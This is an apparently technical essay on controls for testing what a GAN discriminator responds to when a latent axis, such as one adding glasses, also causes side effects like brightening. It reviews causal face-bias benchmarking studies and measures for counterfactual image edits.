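*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines what it means for part of an image to cause a response. Its main example uses black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes a certain behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect, but a hidden factor both produces vertical bars and makes the behaviour more likely. In observational data, the two bars predict the behaviour equally well. Drawing a vertical bar into an image doesn't change the hidden factor, so it doesn't make the behaviour more likely.

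Two images belong to the same causal class if showing either one gives the behaviour the same probability. The visual cause is the variable whose value is an image's causal class. A feature is a spurious correlate if it helps predict the behaviour only through hidden factors.

A trained discriminator is a simpler case. If the rest of the batch stays fixed, its score depends only on the image, so no hidden factor can affect the score except through the image. All images with the same score therefore form one causal class, and the visual cause, in this sense, is just the score itself. This is correct, but it doesn't show whether glasses affect the score.

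Chalupka and colleagues' definition of an intervention is more useful here. Intervening on one feature means finding an image in which that feature has its new value and the other relevant features keep their old ones. They note that two features, such as average brightness and the presence of a shape, may involve the same pixels, and that changing one without the other can be impossible. Adding glasses with dark frames, for example, slightly lowers an image's average brightness. A prober has to decide whether to count that darkening as part of the glasses or cancel it by brightening the rest of the image.

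Chalupka and colleagues also train a "manipulator", which searches for the most similar image that produces a different response. In the experiment with bars, it failed on almost 40% of images at first and on about 6% after 20 rounds of testing and retraining. They describe choosing the closest image as a heuristic, since the manipulator does not check that the other features stay the same. For an ordinary discriminator, the closest image with the opposite classification may well be an adversarial example that looks identical to the original, so keeping the change small does not guarantee that only the intended feature changes.

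### Controls that stay inside the generator

The easiest control is to fix the noise inputs, which prevents random changes in hairs and pores from adding to the effect of the latent. This doesn't prevent unintended changes caused by the latent itself. It also ties the result to one draw of the noise, so some traversals are worth repeating with other draws. Scoring the same latent code with many noise draws shows how much the score varies from noise alone.

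A re-generated but unedited image is essential when the traversal starts from a photograph. Without it, the photograph and the edited image differ both in glasses and in whether a generator made them. *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* gives an idea of how much this second difference can matter. The researchers found latent codes that approximately reproduced photographs of faces, cats and cars, made variants with other colours or poses, and averaged a classifier's outputs over the photograph and its variants:

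output = (1 − α) · C(photograph) + α · (average of C over the variants)

Keeping the photograph in the average is useful because the classifier tended to be less accurate on the reconstructions. The researchers had to choose the weight α for each task. For cars, adding the variants raised accuracy from 96.6% to 96.9%, and further training the classifier on generated images raised it to 97.9%. For cats, the variants did not help a classifier trained only on photographs. On ImageNet, reconstruction reduced performance substantially.

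In the same study, researchers altered face photographs to fool a smile classifier, and reconstructing the images with the generator restored much of the lost accuracy. Reconstruction can therefore remove both useful detail and faint patterns that affect a network. A discriminator may respond to reconstruction even more strongly than these classifiers did, because it is trained to tell photographs from generated images. This control can't detect artefacts that grow as the code moves. It is also unnecessary when the base image is generated, because the same code and noise reproduce that image exactly.

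Comparing the glasses axis with random latent directions tests whether any change of similar size would have moved the score as much. A prober can draw 99 random directions, for example, and choose a step along each that changes the pixels by the same total amount as the glasses step. If the glasses axis were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest score change. Random pixel noise would be too weak a comparison because it usually has little effect on a network's output, while random latent directions produce coordinated changes in colour, shape and texture. The comparison doesn't show why an axis stands out, however, and in the invented case the reason might well be that the glasses axis brightens every face.

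Another option is to correct the axis. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, by Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, looks for latent directions that change one set of image properties as much as possible while holding another set nearly constant. When the only property to hold constant is average brightness, this reduces to the subtraction that InterFaceGAN uses to remove age from its glasses direction. The direction to subtract is the one along which brightness rises fastest, which comes from the pixels and needs no labels. With 512 latents, holding brightness constant still leaves 511 independent directions. A small step along the corrected axis does not change brightness, so in the invented case it would leave the score at −0.3, because the discriminator there responds only to brightness.

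The correction becomes less accurate as the step grows. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect the error of a straight path to grow with the square of the distance, so their better method recalculates the direction at every step. On faces, this method changed the hair about as much as the straight path did but altered the person's identity less. In pictures of living rooms, a piece of furniture they tried to hold fixed still often moved slightly at each step, and artefacts became more visible further from the start. The prober must also name or compute the property to hold fixed, so the method cannot remove a side effect that nobody suspects.

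### Controls on the pixels

Pasting the glasses from the edited image into the base image removes side effects elsewhere in the picture. If the discriminator's classification still flips, the changes to the background, hair and overall lighting weren't needed to flip it. Pasting everything except the eye region from the edited image into the base image shows what the side effects outside that region do by themselves.

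The pasted region may also contain unintended changes. In the invented case, suppose the region covers 5% of the picture and is brighter by 0.1 throughout. The picture's average brightness rises by 0.005, and the score goes from −0.3 to −0.28. This brightness change wouldn't affect the conclusion, but altered skin texture around the eyes might. A tight mask reduces this problem but may cut off shadows and reflections that belong to the glasses.

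Pasting can also leave a visible or invisible seam. To measure its effect, one can paste the same eye region from another version of the face without glasses, such as one made with fresh noise or a small step along a random axis. Another version is needed because pasting the base image's own region back would change nothing. If the base image scores −0.3 and both this comparison image and the one with pasted glasses score −1.3, the seam lowered the score by 1 and the glasses had no further effect. This assumes that the seam lowers the score equally in both cases, which may not be true if the frames cross the edge of the mask.

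Filtering can test whether fine detail is responsible for the change in score. A blur splits the difference between the edited and base images into a smooth part and a fine part, which can each be added to the base image separately. Unlike blurring the whole image, this preserves the base image's natural detail. If only the fine part changes the score, the cause could be a side effect such as sharpened textures or upsampling traces. It could also be an intended feature such as thin metal frames, because filtering only separates fine changes from smooth ones.

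In Balakrishnan and colleagues' images, both parts carry visible features. Changing the fine part while holding the smooth part nearly fixed altered expressions and facial features, and doing the reverse altered colours, lighting and shading. Filtering would also miss the error in the invented case, because an ordinary blur leaves average brightness unchanged.

### More faces, other generators and other images

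Averaging over many base images removes side effects that vary randomly from face to face. If such effects typically move the score up or down by 0.4, the error in the mean is about 0.04 for 100 faces and 0.004 for 10,000. But if every step brightens the image by 0.1 and this adds 0.4 to the score, the mean is too high by 0.4 no matter how many faces one tests, and a larger sample makes that wrong estimate look more certain.

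The test can be repeated with a second generator, whose glasses axis may have different side effects. If the score rises along both axes, a side effect specific to one generator is a less likely explanation. But two generators trained on the same photographs may have learned the same link between glasses and age, and a discriminator trained against one generator may respond oddly to another's images. It takes less work to find a second glasses axis in the original generator by another method, such as selecting a single style channel.

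Rendered scenes, which a graphics program draws from exact settings, offer the most control. The program can add glasses to a head and leave the camera, skin and lamps unchanged. But rendered faces may look unlike any of the discriminator's training images, so they are perhaps more useful for checking the method. One could train a small GAN on rendered scenes, probe its discriminator through the latents, and then vary the true factors in the renderer to see whether the results agree. Even in a rendered scene, glasses cast shadows, and the experimenter has to decide whether those count as side effects.

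Comparing the discriminator's outputs for photographs of the same person with and without glasses, taken moments apart, shows whether an effect extends to real faces. The photographs should come from outside the training set, because the discriminator may have memorised training images. The person may still move or change expression between photographs. Finding no effect would not prove the traversal result wrong, because a discriminator can respond differently to real and generated glasses.

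### Measuring the side effects instead of removing them

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* allows for an axis changing more than one thing, measures the other changes, and corrects for them statistically. Earlier work on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), a set of portraits of members of six national parliaments, had found that three commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. The study tested gender classifiers to find out whether skin colour caused those errors or was merely correlated with something else in the photographs that did.

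Researchers generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, had people rate their attributes, and fitted linear models to find a latent direction for each attribute. They used human ratings instead of a classifier because the classifier's biases would have affected the directions. They then adjusted each direction so that, according to the fitted models, moving along it would not change the other attributes. Before this adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

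Next, they made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated each image for these three attributes and for age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. Each image received five ratings per attribute. The researchers used the ratings, not the generator's settings, as the true values of the attributes. In one set, for example, raters saw a man in an image that was supposed to show a woman. After removing images that looked fake, were ambiguous, or showed children or teenagers, they had 5,335 left.

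They tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced dataset. On PPB, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on those with long hair.

To separate the attributes further, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier makes an error. In its simpler linear form, the model is

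error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

where each x is 1 if the image has a certain attribute and 0 otherwise. Each β estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to correlations in PPB, which contains almost no light-skinned women with short hair. If short hair causes errors and is more common among the dark-skinned women, the errors will appear to be due to skin colour. The PPB results suggest training on more pictures of dark-skinned women, whereas the results from the generated faces suggest adding pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

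This is good evidence that hair length matters to these two classifiers, but the evidence that skin colour doesn't matter is weaker. After collecting the ratings, the researchers noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier could use earrings to recognise women, which could make dark-skinned women artificially easy to classify and hide a real disadvantage due to skin colour. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not correct for them. The commercial systems might also behave differently, since the study didn't test them on generated faces.

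A side effect was less of a problem if people had rated it. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which probably explains why long hair did not increase the errors on men. The regression included facial hair, so the analysis could at least partly allow for this.

The regression must also leave out attributes caused by the one under study. If glasses lower a discriminator's score partly by casting a shadow on the cheeks, including the shadow as a separate attribute would remove part of the effect of glasses.

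For a discriminator, the regression should predict the score and include calculated measurements such as brightness, colour and high-frequency content, because raters can't see faint changes. The side effects must also vary independently of the feature. If every step along the glasses axis adds exactly 0.1 to brightness, regression can't separate the effect of glasses from that of brightness. If the added brightness ranges from 0.02 to 0.18 across faces, the score changes in the invented case will range from 0.08 to 0.72. Plotting score change against added brightness then gives a straight line through zero, so brightness accounts for the entire change in score.

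### Later studies with the same design

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the design to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They used EG3D, a generator that sets the angle of the head explicitly, so they could turn a face without having to find a latent direction for pose. A separate network changed the lighting, and latent directions changed age and expression. This produced 10,200 faces and 48,000 pairs.

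Generated faces don't belong to real people, so nine people judged whether the faces in each pair looked like the same person. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. All three recognition systems made the fewest errors on white faces, and one did noticeably worse on Black women. The systems' similarity scores for the same generated person fell as the head turned.

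Liang and colleagues used several of the controls described above. They made everything except the head white, partly because some backgrounds contained artefacts, and removed images that looked too artificial. Raters might have matched two faces by their nearly identical hair, so they also repeated the analysis with the hair removed and found similar trends. Unlike the 2020 study, they used a classifier to label the faces from which they learned the race and gender directions, so the classifier's biases may have affected those directions. They also acknowledge that the edits sometimes changed other attributes or produced artefacts.

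*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) applied the approach to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. It varied age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose independently, and measured how strongly CLIP associated each face with words that describe social impressions. Lighting affected these associations as much as age did. If moving along an age axis also changes the lighting slightly, that could therefore be a serious problem for some networks, even though most people would consider it a minor flaw in the edit.

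### Counting unintended changes in counterfactual images

Researchers who develop methods for making counterfactual images also test for unintended changes. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines three common measures. Write F(x, a, a′) for the image that a method produces from x when it changes the attributes from a to a′. Then

- composition is the distance between x and F(x, a, a), where the method runs but changes nothing;
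- reversibility is the distance between x and the image that results from changing a to a′ and back again;
- effectiveness is the error between the requested a′ and the attributes that a trained predictor finds in F(x, a, a′).

The glasses axis in the invented example would pass all three tests. A step of zero reproduces the base image, a step forward and back returns to the same latent code, and a predictor would detect the glasses. None of these tests would detect the extra brightness.

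These measures can also be uninformative for other reasons. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition, which tests an edit that changes nothing, because its method strengthens edits by treating changed and unchanged attributes differently. When nothing changes, one obvious setting turns this off, so the test misses the part of the method that might cause side effects. Reversibility can detect gradual damage in methods that process the image afresh each time. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) measures it after one and after three cycles of editing and reversing, because repetition can expose errors too small to notice after fewer cycles.

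Other tests check directly for unrequested changes. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a measure of the average number of facial attributes changed. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) measures the distance between the original and edited images in a latent space. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), people judge how close the two images look. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) has a vision-language model describe a frame before and after an edit, leaving out the attributes being edited, and then compares the meanings of the two descriptions.

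An attribute count misses any change that is not on the list, and a written description probably wouldn't mention a slight brightening. None of these methods measure how the discriminator responds to a side effect, so a prober also needs to apply the side effect by itself and record the discriminator's score.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) reports that one of its models produced much the same face for many requests, whichever face it was supposed to edit. Common measures of effectiveness and identity did not reveal the problem, because the outputs had the requested attribute and their distance from the originals was similar to that of proper edits. Comparing the outputs with one another would reveal it.

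The same work measures how much of a requested change an edit delivers. On brain scans, the two sets of edits it compares achieved 82.1% and 46.8% of the requested increase in the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. This check is also useful in a traversal, because if a step adds clear glasses to only half the faces, the average score change will understate the effect of glasses but include the full effect of any brightening.

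### An order of checks for a discriminator

Pasting and filtering are riskier with a discriminator than with a smile classifier, because the discriminator may react to the editing itself. A seam could look fake and lower the score. Blurring could lower it too, or raise it by removing traces that mark the image as generated. It therefore makes sense to start with controls that use the generator's own images:

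1. Take both networks from the same checkpoint, fix the noise and the rest of the batch, and find out how much the score varies when only the noise changes.
2. Subtract each base image from its edited version and average the differences over many faces. Random changes cancel, so a systematic shift in colour or texture may appear that is invisible in any single pair. Faces should be aligned for this, and position-independent measurements such as average brightness are worth recording as well.
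3. Compare the axis with random directions that change the pixels by the same amount. If its effect is not unusual, there is little reason to credit glasses.
4. Apply each measured side effect to the base images without adding glasses. A slight change of brightness or colour is less likely to look artificial than a paste.
5. Correct the axis so that those side effects stay nearly constant, check that the glasses still appear, and repeat the traversals.
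6. Paste in the glasses and, separately, the smooth and fine parts of the change. Give the comparison images the same seams or filtering, and disregard the result if the editing alone moves the score much further than the original traversal did.
7. Repeat the main tests with a glasses axis found by another method, at other checkpoints, and on new photographs.

The fourth step would already expose the error in the invented case. If the effect of glasses remains in the fifth step but disappears in the sixth, the cause may be a side effect outside the pasted region, or the editing may have hidden a real effect. Pasting in the glasses from the corrected axis and then adding back the rest of the picture one region at a time can help locate the change responsible.
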